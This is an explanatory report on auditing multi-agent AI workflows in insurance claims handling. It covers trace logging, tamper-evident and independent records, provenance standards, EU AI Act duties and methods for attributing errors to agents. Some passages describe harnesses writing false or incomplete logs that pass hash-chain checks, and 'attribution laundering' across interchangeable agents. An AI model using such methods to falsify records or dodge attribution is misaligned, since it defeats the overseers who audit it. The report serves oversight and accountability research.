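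Three people with experience of debugging such systems then named the agent and the step responsible for each failure, defining the step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. They settled uncertain cases by discussion. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with more than two people. The paper describes an even split of the traces among the three but does not report how many traces more than one person labelled, so the number of cases behind these two figures is unclear. The lower figure for steps suggests that even experts with the full trace often disagree about where a failure began.

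Chen and colleagues next had a language model, GPT-4o, search each trace and name the agent and the step. They repeated the test with parts of the trace removed:

| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither inputs nor metadata | 54% | 17% |

The paper's main result is that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%. This is the relative gain from 17% to 30% in finding the right step, which amounts to 13 more failures out of every 100, or about 29 of the 220. The paper also describes the 76% as a drop in accuracy in one place, which is an error, because going from 30% to 17% is a drop of 43%. For naming the agent, the relative gain is 22% and the absolute gain is 12 percentage points.

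Most of the loss on steps comes from removing the inputs. Removing only the inputs lowered the score by 11 points, removing only the metadata lowered it by seven, and removing both lowered it by 13. The separate losses add up to more than 13 because the fields overlap. For example, a prompt appears both in the metadata and in the input of any step that uses it. Once the inputs were gone, removing the metadata lowered the score by only two more points, or about four traces, which could easily be chance.

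Even with every field, the model identified the wrong step in seven out of ten failures. The best of the five methods tested, which also reran parts of the workflow, identified the correct agent in 67% of failures and the correct step in 33%. The worst, which repeatedly halved the trace to find the step, reached 39% and 13%. In all these tests the model also had the task's correct answer or the results of the software tests. Without that information, the accuracy of the method in the table fell from 66% to 59% for agents and from 30% to 26% for steps. An insurer would not have the correct answer for any claim it had not yet adjudicated.

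Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o, and the study doesn't show whether a stronger model would lose as much without the inputs. But no model can read text that the log doesn't contain. In case 2045, an output-only log fits both a careless agent and a truncated handoff, so even a stronger model could only guess which occurred. Chen and colleagues found the same problem in an older benchmark, Who&When, whose traces have outputs but not full inputs. They judged that developers could not reliably trace at least 21% of its 184 failures from those logs.

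Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The model identified the right step in only 8% of failures that began in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. The researchers suggest that a bad early plan may do no visible damage until much later. The misread date in case 2041 was also an early error, made at step 1 and visible only at step 4. But that case has only five steps, which are much easier to check than the 29 model calls in an average Magentic-One run.

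### Who should write the log

Most agents run inside a harness, the software that calls the model, carries out its tool requests and writes the log. The only record of what the harness did is therefore the one it wrote itself. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model assessed the frameworks, and a second model from another company reached the same verdict on 15 of the 16.

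A log can omit events without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, one of the systems in TraceElephant, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The saved records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a separate copy of the traffic between the harness and the model.

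The usual protection for a log is a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing a single letter of the text changes the code. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who edits an old entry has to recalculate every later hash to hide the change. The organisation could do this itself, so the log is tamper-evident only if someone outside the organisation holds a copy of a recent hash.

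A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in the other 14. The chain passed its check every time.

Even careful readers miss many altered records. The researchers made one change to each of 115 records and mixed the altered versions with the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A majority vote of three human readers caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

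A second record, kept where the harness couldn't write to it, worked much better. It contained all the traffic between the harness and the model, and every process the harness started or file it changed. A program then compared this record with the harness's own log. Anything missing from the harness's log was an omission, and anything found only there was an invention or a rewrite. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

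In an earlier test on records from another model, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms had one harmless cause, and only one false alarm remained after the researchers added exemptions to the rules. An insurer should expect to make similar adjustments. All of these tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to claims handling.

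The insurer can easily keep two second records. It can route every request to the model through a gateway, a separate program that forwards the request and keeps a copy, much as Chen and colleagues did. The policy database can also log its own lookups and results. If the policy agent reports a start date of cover that it never looked up, the database log will have no matching entry. A different team should run the gateway and the database log, so that the people responsible for the agents can't edit the evidence about them.

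The logging points need to cover every route by which agents can affect one another. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes five: calls to a model, calls to a tool, messages between agents, writes to memory and delegation of tasks. In its design, each channel numbers its entries, so a log that jumps from 16 to 18 shows that an entry is missing. But a message between agents that bypasses the logging points never gets a number, so the log shows no gap.

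An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. If a reviewer asked the policy agent why it ignored the plumber's invoice, the language model would generate a new, plausible answer that may have little to do with what produced the error. Sardianos and colleagues store such explanations but don't treat them as evidence of a cause.

Approvals need an independent record too. If the insurer lets its agents pay claims once a handler has agreed, a line in the agents' own log shouldn't be the only evidence of that agreement. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) recommends relying on an authorisation server, a separate system that permits an agent to act after a signed-in person has approved the action. The server's record should name the exact action, so that approval to pay £800 to the customer's account can't later be used as approval to pay £8,000 to another account.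 The record still can't show whether the handler understood what they were approving.

### When the right finding is "undecidable"

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The firm's policy requires an approval on the authorisation server for each email with an attachment. An auditor compares the agent's log with those of the authorisation server and the mail gateway:

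| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's log, the approval and the delivery all match | The email followed the policy |
| The agent's log shows a click on "confirm", but the server's complete log has no approval | The email broke the policy |
| The server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| The gateway delivered four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists three | Undecidable for the fourth |

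The fourth email cannot be attributed to an agent with certainty because a person could have sent it from the same account. The lost log is also a finding, but reporting it as a missing approval would be wrong because the approval may have existed.

One clear violation disproves the firm's claim, but to prove the claim, the auditor has to know that no email is missing from the records. Zhao shows why the agent's log alone can never establish this. The log could be identical in two versions of March, one in which the agent sent only the logged emails and one in which it also sent an unapproved email and didn't log it. An auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both, so "supported" would be wrong in the second. Signing the log or adding a hash chain doesn't help, because the signatures and hashes would be valid in both versions.

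The same reasoning applies to identifying which agent caused an error. If the insurer had kept only the outputs for case 2045, it could conclude only that the error arose in either the recommendation agent or the handoff. It would need the missing input to tell which. Blaming the recommendation agent without that input could attribute to it an error that arose in the handoff.

Reviewers should therefore be able to record "undecidable" and name the missing field. If 12 of 40 reviewed errors are undecidable and nine of those lack the same agent's inputs, the insurer knows to fix its logging of that agent's inputs. It should also report the 12, because dropping them would make its findings look more certain than they are.

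### Standards for traces

No finished standard covers the whole record. OpenTelemetry's conventions come closest to a common set of field names, but their status is still "Development", so the names can change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. In May, a review by the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timetable for a stable version.

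The changes so far have affected basic fields. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's supplier and reorganised the chat history, and version 1.41 added an operation for running a whole workflow. OpenTelemetry's guidance is also that existing logging software should keep using its old version of the conventions by default until someone opts in to the new one. Two agents in one workflow could therefore log the same fact under different names, so the insurer should store the version of the conventions with every trace. It also has to switch on the recording of agents' instructions, which is off by default, as is the recording of input messages.

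An OpenTelemetry trace mainly records which operations ran, when they ran, and how they were nested. To trace an error, a reviewer also needs to know which outputs depended on which inputs. These dependencies can be recorded using PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for describing where data came from. PROV has three basic types: an entity is a piece of data, an activity is something that happened to it, and an agent is a person or program responsible for the activity.

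In case 2041, PROV would link the recommendation "refuse" to step 5, which generated it. Step 5 used the finding from step 4, step 4 used the date 4 March, and step 1 generated that date from the claim form. A reviewer can follow these links from the recommendation back to the form. Once the insurer knows the date is wrong, it can also follow the links forwards to list every later output that relied on that date.

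PROV predates agents built on language models and has no specific types for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for AI agents, their tools, model calls, prompts and responses. The paper demonstrates the extension on a 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's decision about one layer of metal affects the next, so an error can spread through the whole part. The evaluation is preliminary, and the software records only an agent's name and identifier, so an insurer would have to add the agent's version.

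PROV's links also don't show whether an agent took account of the information it received. At step 4, the policy agent received both the date of loss and the plumber's invoice, so the graph would show that the step used both, even though the agent seems to have ignored the invoice. PROV also can't directly express that the two contradict each other. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this field, proposes adding the relations "support" and "contradict", which would be useful here. But while a program can automatically log that a step received a document, someone has to judge whether two documents conflict, and that judgement can be wrong.

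Zhao reports that an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026, and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. A draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, requires tamper-evident audit records. The draft's minimum fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A record with only these fields would show the insurer that an agent requested a payment, but not the amount or the account.

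### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties on high-risk systems. Four of its articles matter most here. In the version adopted in 2024, they say roughly this:

| Article | Duty | What it leaves open for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Whether a handoff or an agent's full input counts as an event |
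| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, understand its limits and override it | What record would show that they did |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control, usually for at least six months | Who keeps the rest if several companies supply the agents |
| 26 | The organisation using the system must do the same with the logs under its control | Whether it can demand the logs its suppliers hold |

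The EU has amended the Act to postpone these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, have until 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Some systems already on the market also have a grace period.

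The insurer in the running example may not be covered, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of home insurance claims. An insurer that is covered should also check the rules for financial firms, because the Act requires them to keep these logs as part of the documents that financial services law already requires.

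Article 12 lists purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it sets minimum fields only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Longo and colleagues are therefore interpreting the Act when they read it as requiring timestamps, model versions and inputs. Their interpretation is sensible, since it is hard to monitor a system without them. Zhao similarly criticizes the article for requiring records without specifying which of them would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

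An insurer could arguably meet Article 12 with a log that shows only that three agents ran, when they ran and what each one concluded. The article does not clearly require the log to include the truncated text, without which case 2045 is impossible to explain.

The legal duties to keep logs suit a single supplier better than a chain of suppliers. Suppose one company supplies the extraction agent, another runs the model behind it, and the insurer builds the rest. Each has to keep only the logs it controls, so none has the full trace. Sardianos and colleagues argue that the rules are written for an operator that controls its own logs. Until the law covers supplier chains more fully, the insurer needs contracts that give it access to its suppliers' traces.

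Article 14 is the hardest to show compliance with. A log can show that the handler had an override button and sometimes used it, but not whether the handler understood the agents' limits. The handler's responses to seeded errors and decision times, both described earlier, are better evidence of real oversight than a record of clicks.

### Privacy, cost and how long to keep the record

The full input is the most useful field and the most sensitive. A claim file can contain bank details, photographs of the inside of someone's home and a doctor's letter, and a full trace copies them at every step that reads them. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using public test questions instead of real users' data, but an insurer has to log real claims. They then removed possible personal identifiers and checked each trace by hand.

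Redaction has to leave in the details a reviewer needs to trace an error. If the software replaced every date in case 2041 with the word "date", it would protect the customer only slightly and remove all trace of the error from the log. Names and account numbers are safer to replace, as long as the same person gets the same code throughout the run. Otherwise a reviewer couldn't see that an agent had mixed up the customer and the plumber.

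Storage costs grow faster than the number of steps, because agents often pass on everything that came before. Suppose a run makes 20 model calls, and each call's input contains all the earlier text plus 500 new words. The inputs then add up to:

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000 words

Only 10,000 of those words remain once repeated text is removed. The insurer can store each piece of text once and have each step's entry list the pieces it received, in order. The entry must also record how much of each piece reached the model, to avoid the mistake in case 2045. A reviewer can then rebuild the input from its pieces and compare its hash with a stored hash of the complete original. If the hashes differ, something has changed.

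A second record requires extra storage. Dai and colleagues calculate that their second record needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, but it took up 2.78 times the space because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each copy. Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields needed to settle the question, which also limits how many places store a customer's data.

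The insurer could delete the full inputs after a year, say, and keep the identifiers, versions, outputs and hashes for longer. If a dispute arises later and the customer still has a copy of a document, the hash can confirm that the agents read the same one. An ordinary hash gives little privacy for short entries such as dates, because someone could hash every date in the past century in well under a second and find the match. The insurer should therefore add a secret key to the calculation.

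The audit trail should keep the full trace for every overridden claim and for a random sample of agreements, drawn before anyone knows which of them contain errors. When an agent and a handler make the same error, the claim is logged as an agreement. If the traces for agreements were deleted early, an adjudicator could still find that both sides were wrong, but nobody could find out which agent introduced the error.

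## What makes an agent responsible for an error

A complete trace of case 2041 contains everything each agent read and wrote, but the insurer still has to decide whether the extraction agent, which misread the date at step 1, or the policy agent, which missed the contradiction at step 4, was responsible for the wrong "refuse". Researchers define the responsible step in several ways, which lead to different agents:

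| Definition | Step in case 2041 | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|
| First visible mistake | 1 with the claim form open, 4 without it | Extraction or policy |
| Earliest step whose correction would have reversed the outcome | 1 | Extraction |
| Point at which failure became inevitable | 4, if the policy agent had to check the dates | Policy |

### The first visible mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) defines the first mistake as the earliest incorrect step in a run. Two annotators working separately agreed fairly well on which step that was (kappa = 0.73).

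The error at step 1 is obvious to a reviewer who has the claim form open. If the reviewer reads only the agents' outputs, "4 March" looks like any other date, and the first apparent error is that the policy agent ignored the thirty-day gap before the plumber's visit.

The first mistake may also be harmless. If the policy agent had first misspelled the customer's street, this definition would make it responsible for a refusal that had nothing to do with the spelling. The annotators found some runs that succeeded despite a mistake and others that failed without any single decisive mistake.

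### The earliest correction that would have worked

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark and a definition that excludes harmless mistakes. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success:

Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

- τ is the run as it happened.
- Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds.
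- i is the agent that made the mistake, and t is the step where it did so.
- τ^(i,t) is the same run with that mistake corrected. The steps before t stay the same and the later ones change accordingly.
- Δ(i,t) is 1 if the mistake is decisive.

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the agent that made the earliest one (the one with the smallest t) is responsible. In case 2041, correcting the mistake at either step 1 or step 4 would have led to "pay", so both mistakes are decisive. The extraction agent is responsible because it made the mistake at step 1.

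Someone has to decide what counts as a mistake before using the formula, because changing "refuse" to "pay" at step 5 would also have reversed the outcome, even though the recommendation agent made no mistake given the finding it received.

The definition is also vague about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness", which could mean that every later agent also gets its step right. *ReCast* (2026) also uses the earliest-decisive-error rule but reruns the system from the corrected step, so later agents can still make mistakes. The two versions give different answers when a run contains a second, unrelated error.

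### The point at which failure became inevitable

Chen and colleagues, who built TraceElephant, look for the moment when nothing could save the run any more:

t* = the smallest t for which Ω(T≤t ⊕ T′) = 0 for every T′ in C(T≤t)

- T≤t is the trace up to and including step t.
- C(T≤t) is the set of all feasible ways the run could continue from there, and T′ is one of them.
- ⊕ joins the two parts into a complete run.
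- Ω is 1 if the complete run succeeds and 0 if it fails, the reverse of Z.
- t* is the responsible step, and the agent that acted at t* is the responsible agent.

After step 1 of case 2041, the policy agent could still have compared the burst with the plumber's visit and asked for a check. After step 4, the recommendation agent had only the finding "not covered", so every realistic continuation ended in "refuse". Failure became inevitable at step 4, so the policy agent is responsible.

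Chen and colleagues count a missed chance to recover against a later agent only if that agent was explicitly responsible for checking, a condition their formula leaves out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a verifier shouldn't inherit responsibility for a check nobody assigned to it. If the policy agent were prompted only to compare the date of loss with the start of cover, the extraction agent would remain responsible.

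The word "feasible" is harder to define. If the policy agent never notices contradictory dates, the run was unrecoverable after step 1, but if it notices them half the time, the run was still recoverable until step 4. An insurer that improved its policy agent could therefore make that agent responsible for failures that would not have been its responsibility before.

*AgentRx* (2026) avoids guessing what was feasible by choosing the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. In case 2041, that is step 1. *Failure as a Process* (2026) uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that the researchers never observed a recovery, not that recovery was impossible.

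*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes a more measurable version, the point of commitment, which is the latest step at which letting the agent decide again clearly changes how often the run fails. If the policy agent sometimes catches the contradiction, the point of commitment is step 4.

Without a fixed definition of responsibility, even experts disagree about which steps are responsible for a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts mark every step they considered responsible for failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The paper argues that several answers can be valid at once, for example because one expert expects an agent to search the web first while another accepts starting with code. But an expert who overlooked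 a mistake would produce the same disagreement, so the figures don't show how many of the marks were justified.

### When two errors are each enough

Case 2046 is a claim for a stolen laptop. The extraction agent misreads the date of the theft as a day before cover began. The policy agent then looks up an old version of the policy, which excludes laptops. Either error alone would have led to "refuse".

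If the insurer corrects only the date or only the old policy and runs the agents again, they still refuse because of the other error. Neither error is decisive, so under *ReCast*'s version of the definition, no agent is responsible for the refusal, even though it contains two obvious mistakes. If every later step becomes correct after the first correction, the extraction agent is solely responsible instead.

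*DCFA* (2026) suggests choosing the step whose correction most reduces the failure. That could work for a report with ten wrong figures, where one correction might fix six of them. It doesn't help when the only outcomes are "pay" and "refuse", because no single correction changes the outcome.

A better method is to look for the smallest set of errors whose joint correction prevents the failure. In case 2046, that set contains both errors. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tested this method on simulated payment cases with known faults, such as lost or delayed messages. In 70 of the cases, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one fault at a time identified the cause in none of these cases, while searching for the smallest set identified it in all 70. The programs handling the payments followed fixed rules, so results would probably be less clear for agents built on language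 models.

Sharma's study also shows that a method can wrongly blame an agent if its list of possible causes is too short. A method that could consider only the agent's own actions blamed the agent in all 365 cases where faulty messages had caused the loss, because it could not identify a message as the cause. The same method would have to blame an agent in case 2045, where the software cut off the end of the policy agent's report. The insurer should therefore include handoffs, databases and other software among the possible causes.

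### When an agent simply stops

Case 2047 is a claim for storm damage. The policy agent requests the weather record, gets no reply and stops. Ten minutes later, the software closes the run and enters "refuse", the insurer's default when there is no finding on cover.

When an agent's error is an omission, the trace contains no wrong answer to correct. The Who&When definition is hard to apply to omissions because it requires a mistaken action at a numbered step. In *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), 33 of 391 annotated errors (8.4%) were omissions.

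*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) treats a required action that never happened as a possible cause of an error. For case 2047, the insurer would add an entry such as "policy agent reports a failed lookup", mark it as missing, and ask what would have happened if the agent had reported the failure. This works only if the insurer has written down what each agent must do, because otherwise the list of things the agents didn't do is endless.

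Omissions are easy to overlook when assigning responsibility for an error. Du and Chen simulated 74 accidents in which a machine struck a worker because nobody had issued a required halt. Language models asked to name the responsible party blamed an innocent one in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the prompt listed the party that had stayed silent. Du and Chen also report that in 58.7% of the traces in the Who&When benchmark, a verifier or coordinating agent said nothing about the decisive error and is not named in the benchmark's answer. They identified these agents by their role names, which is weak evidence that each one had a duty to speak up.

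### Grading responsibility

Naming one agent is often too crude. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing the cause would change the outcome. In case 2046, correcting the misread date changes the outcome only after someone corrects the policy version, so N is 1 and each error has a degree of 1/2. In case 2041, correcting either error alone changes the outcome, so N is 0 and each error has a degree of 1. The degrees don't need to add up to 1 because they are not shares of a total.

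Sardianos and colleagues grade an agent's causal effect by how much the probability of harm falls when the agent is suppressed:

v(X) = P(φ) − P(φ | do(X ← ⊥))

- φ is the harm, here a wrong recommendation to refuse.
- P(φ) is the probability of that harm when the system runs again from the recorded trace.
- do(X ← ⊥) means that agent X does nothing and the others receive no output from it. They can still react and compensate.
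- v(X) is the suppression effect of X.

Suppose the insurer runs two policy agents, A and B, on every claim, and the recommendation is "refuse" if either finds no cover. Both receive the wrong date from case 2041. Agent A detects the contradiction with the invoice in 2% of reruns and agent B in 10%. With both running, the recommendation is almost always "refuse", so P(φ) is about 1.

Without agent A, agent B still gets it wrong 90% of the time, so v(A) = 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. Without agent B, the harm occurs 98% of the time, so v(B) = 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. Judged separately, neither agent seems to matter much. But suppose the recommendation agent refuses only 10% of the time when both are removed. Their joint effect is then v(A,B) = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

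When agents are redundant, the effect of removing any one agent can be close to zero because another agent makes up for its absence. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave every agent an identical copy and found that this effect fell to zero for all of them.

Sardianos and colleagues measure the gap with what they call a synergy residual, the share of the joint effect that the single effects leave unexplained:

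ρ = [v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B)] / v(A,B) = (0.90 − 0.10 − 0.02) / 0.90 = 0.87

The researchers calculate this measure for all agents in a system, but this example uses only the two policy agents because suppressing every agent would leave no recommendation. A value near 1 means that the combination caused the harm and no agent was decisive alone. Someone could create this pattern deliberately by spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents, which the researchers call attribution laundering. But an insurer that runs two policy agents for reliability would get the same high value, and nobody has yet tested which values should cause concern.

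A backup agent that starts only when the first one fails needs a different calculation. Suppressing the first agent would start the backup, which might make the same mistake and hide the first agent's effect. Sardianos and colleagues therefore also calculate the effect while holding selected events as they happened in the original run. If the backup was idle then, it stays idle, and the calculation shows the first agent's effect. This doesn't help with agents A and B, because both ran, and keeping B's wrong finding still leads to a refusal without A.

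### Dividing the effect between two agents

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the joint effect fairly between the two. It adds the agents to the suppressed group one at a time, records how much each addition reduces the harm, and averages over every possible order. Two agents have only two orders:

| Order of suppression | Reduction from A | Reduction from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
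| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The values add up to the joint effect of 0.90. Agent A gets the larger value because it detects the contradiction less often. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the advantages of this division: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and an agent that contributed nothing gets zero.

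The method also handles errors that are harmful only together, like the two in case 2041. Correcting either error prevents the refusal, so each has an effect of 1, and the effects add up to 2 for a single refusal. The Shapley value instead gives each error 0.5. Shah tested an estimate of the Shapley value on an artificial three-step run that usually failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimate gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third almost nothing, so the sum was close to the true total of 0.91.

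An insurer that only wants to know what to fix may not need the full division of responsibility. In Sharma's payment cases, finding the smallest sufficient repair took an average of 2.3 reruns, compared with 280 for computing the Shapley values.

None of these effects shows that an agent did anything wrong. Suppressing the recommendation agent in case 2041 would also have prevented the "refuse", so the agent has a large suppression effect even though its answer followed from its input.

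### Cause, blame and liability

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises psychological theories of blame, in which causing an outcome doesn't by itself establish responsibility or blame. People also ask whether someone foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted freely. These questions make more sense for the people who designed or approved the workflow than for an extraction agent that misread a date.

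Du and Chen borrow a more practical four-part structure from the law of negligence: whether the agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach caused the outcome, and what harm followed. The recommendation agent in case 2041 was a cause of the outcome but breached no duty. The extraction agent in case 2042 misread the date but caused no harm, because the cover had begun in 2024. A record that lists only one culprit per failure cannot include either finding.

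The finding of who is culpable depends heavily on how the insurer writes the duties. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, not the causal facts, the finding changed in 69.8% of their test cases. The insurer should therefore write the duties before it reviews any failures and store the version it used with each finding.

Legal liability is a further step, and it falls on people and companies. Sardianos and colleagues propose tracing each agent to whoever it acted for, then considering what that party could have foreseen and controlled. If a supplier sold the insurer an extraction agent that it knew misread British dates, the supplier's contract and warnings would matter as much as the trace. A proposed EU directive would have helped claimants by letting courts presume causation unless the defendant disproved it, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Du and Chen intend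 their findings as evidence for courts and insurers, who would still decide how to divide liability.

It may be better to repair an error somewhere other than in the agent that caused it. The insurer could tell the extraction agent to expect British dates, but a customer in the United States might still write the month first. Separate boxes for day and month on the claim form would remove the ambiguity. A simple program that compares the date of loss with the invoice would catch other misread dates. For each error, the insurer should record where it began, which required check missed it and where to repair it, because these can be three different places.

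The handler is also part of the causal chain. If the handler in case 2041 had accepted "refuse", correcting that decision would also have prevented the harm. The handler's job includes checking the recommendation, so under Chen and colleagues' definition the responsible step would move from the policy agent to the handler. The same would happen with almost every agent error that reached a customer, so the agents would look nearly faultless.

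The insurer can avoid this by analysing the recommendation and the decision separately. For the recommendation, the run ends at "refuse", and only the agents, their software and their inputs can be responsible. For the decision, the analysis also includes the handler, what was on the screen and how much time the insurer allowed. The insurer chose those working conditions, and a handler given thirty seconds and a one-line summary had very little chance to catch the misread date, unlike one given an hour and the plumber's invoice.

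## Finding the responsible agent by reading the log

Once the insurer has chosen a definition of responsibility, someone has to apply it to each failed trace, which is slow. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 failures in the Who&When benchmark, or nearly half an hour per failure. Zhang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, therefore tested whether a language model could read the log instead.

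Researchers use the term "judge" for a model that receives the task and the log and names an agent and a step as the cause of a failure. This avoids the cost of rerunning the workflow, but without a rerun there is no confirmation that correcting the named step would have prevented the failure.

### Three ways to question a judge

Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures, and each loses information at a different point.

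In the **all-at-once** method, the judge reads the complete log and names the agent and the step in a single answer. It has all the information, but language models often overlook details in a long text. Case 2041 has only five steps, so a good model will probably notice that a burst on 4 March doesn't fit an emergency call-out on 3 April. In a run of 100 steps, it may work out which agent went wrong but have only a rough idea of the step.

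In the step-by-step method, the judge reads the log from the beginning and decides after each step whether that step contains a mistake. It stops at the first step it judges to be mistaken, so it never reads what happened afterwards. In case 2041, step 1 turns 03/04/2026 into 4 March, which is a valid American reading, and the invoice that contradicts it appears only at step 2. A judge that has let step 1 pass can't go back, so it may blame step 2, where the dates first clash, even though step 2 is correct.

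The chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of the log. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has only a 23% chance of reaching step 30 without one.

In **halving**, the judge reads the whole log and decides which half contains the mistake. It then receives only that half and chooses again, until one step is left, so each choice discards evidence. If the judge picks steps 4 and 5 of case 2041, because the policy agent overlooked an obvious gap there, it can no longer select step 1. If it picks steps 1 to 3, it no longer sees the finding that resulted from the wrong date. A log of 64 steps takes six choices, and a judge that makes each one correctly 80% of the time finds the right step in only 26% of runs.

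### The first results

The Who&When failures come from 127 systems that answered questions from two public test sets. An algorithm assembled 126 of them, each a team of agents for a single question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, supplied 58 failures, with logs of up to 130 steps.

The three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each failure, they named one agent and one step, gave a reason, and marked the answer as certain or uncertain. Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their answers. They discussed the uncertain answers until everyone agreed, without taking a majority vote, and then each expert checked another's answers.

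The main tests used GPT-4o as the judge. These are averages across both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the question in the judge's prompt:

| Procedure | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' headline accuracies are 53.5% for finding the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the right step, but no single procedure achieved both. The 14.2% is less than three percentage points better than guessing. On the assembled teams, the step-by-step judge found the right step in 25.5% of failures when it had the correct answer to the task and 15.3% when it didn't.

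On the longest Magentic-One logs, all three procedures almost never found the decisive step. A near miss can still save a reviewer time. The all-at-once judge came within five steps of the decisive step in 43% of Magentic-One failures, compared with 34% for the step-by-step judge.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the two judges. The all-at-once judge named the agent, and the step-by-step judge then checked only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on Magentic-One from 7.9% to 12.3%, but it used about 149,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that providers usually charge for), compared with 17,000 for the all-at-once judge alone.

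The judges did better on totals than on individual failures. With all three procedures, they identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors, and the experts did too. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an agent that takes many of the steps could be blamed most often even if the judges were guessing.

### Newer models on the same failures

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eleven newer models the 126 failures from the assembled teams, using the all-at-once procedure and cutting each step to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 did best, identifying the decisive step in 45.2% of failures, whereas GPT-4o had identified it in about 13% of the same failures with the same basic procedure. In separate tests, repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%, so recent frontier models still miss the decisive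 step about half the time.

GPT-5.5's lead over the next three models was small enough to be due to chance. Questioning the models step by step or by repeatedly halving the log rarely helped, so the small advantage of the step-by-step procedure in 2025 may have been specific to older models.

The Who&When benchmark may account for some of the judge's misses. Its logs lack the agents' full inputs, and a judge that names a different but defensible step counts as wrong. However, the benchmark has been public since 2025, and newer models may have seen its labels in training, which could inflate their scores.

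Who&When Pro, a successor with 12,326 traces, gets its labels differently. Its developers inject an error at one step of a run by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, then let the run continue, so they already know where the error is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested judges on 311 of these runs, all from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about moving household objects. GPT-4.1 found the step with the injected error in 58.8% of them.

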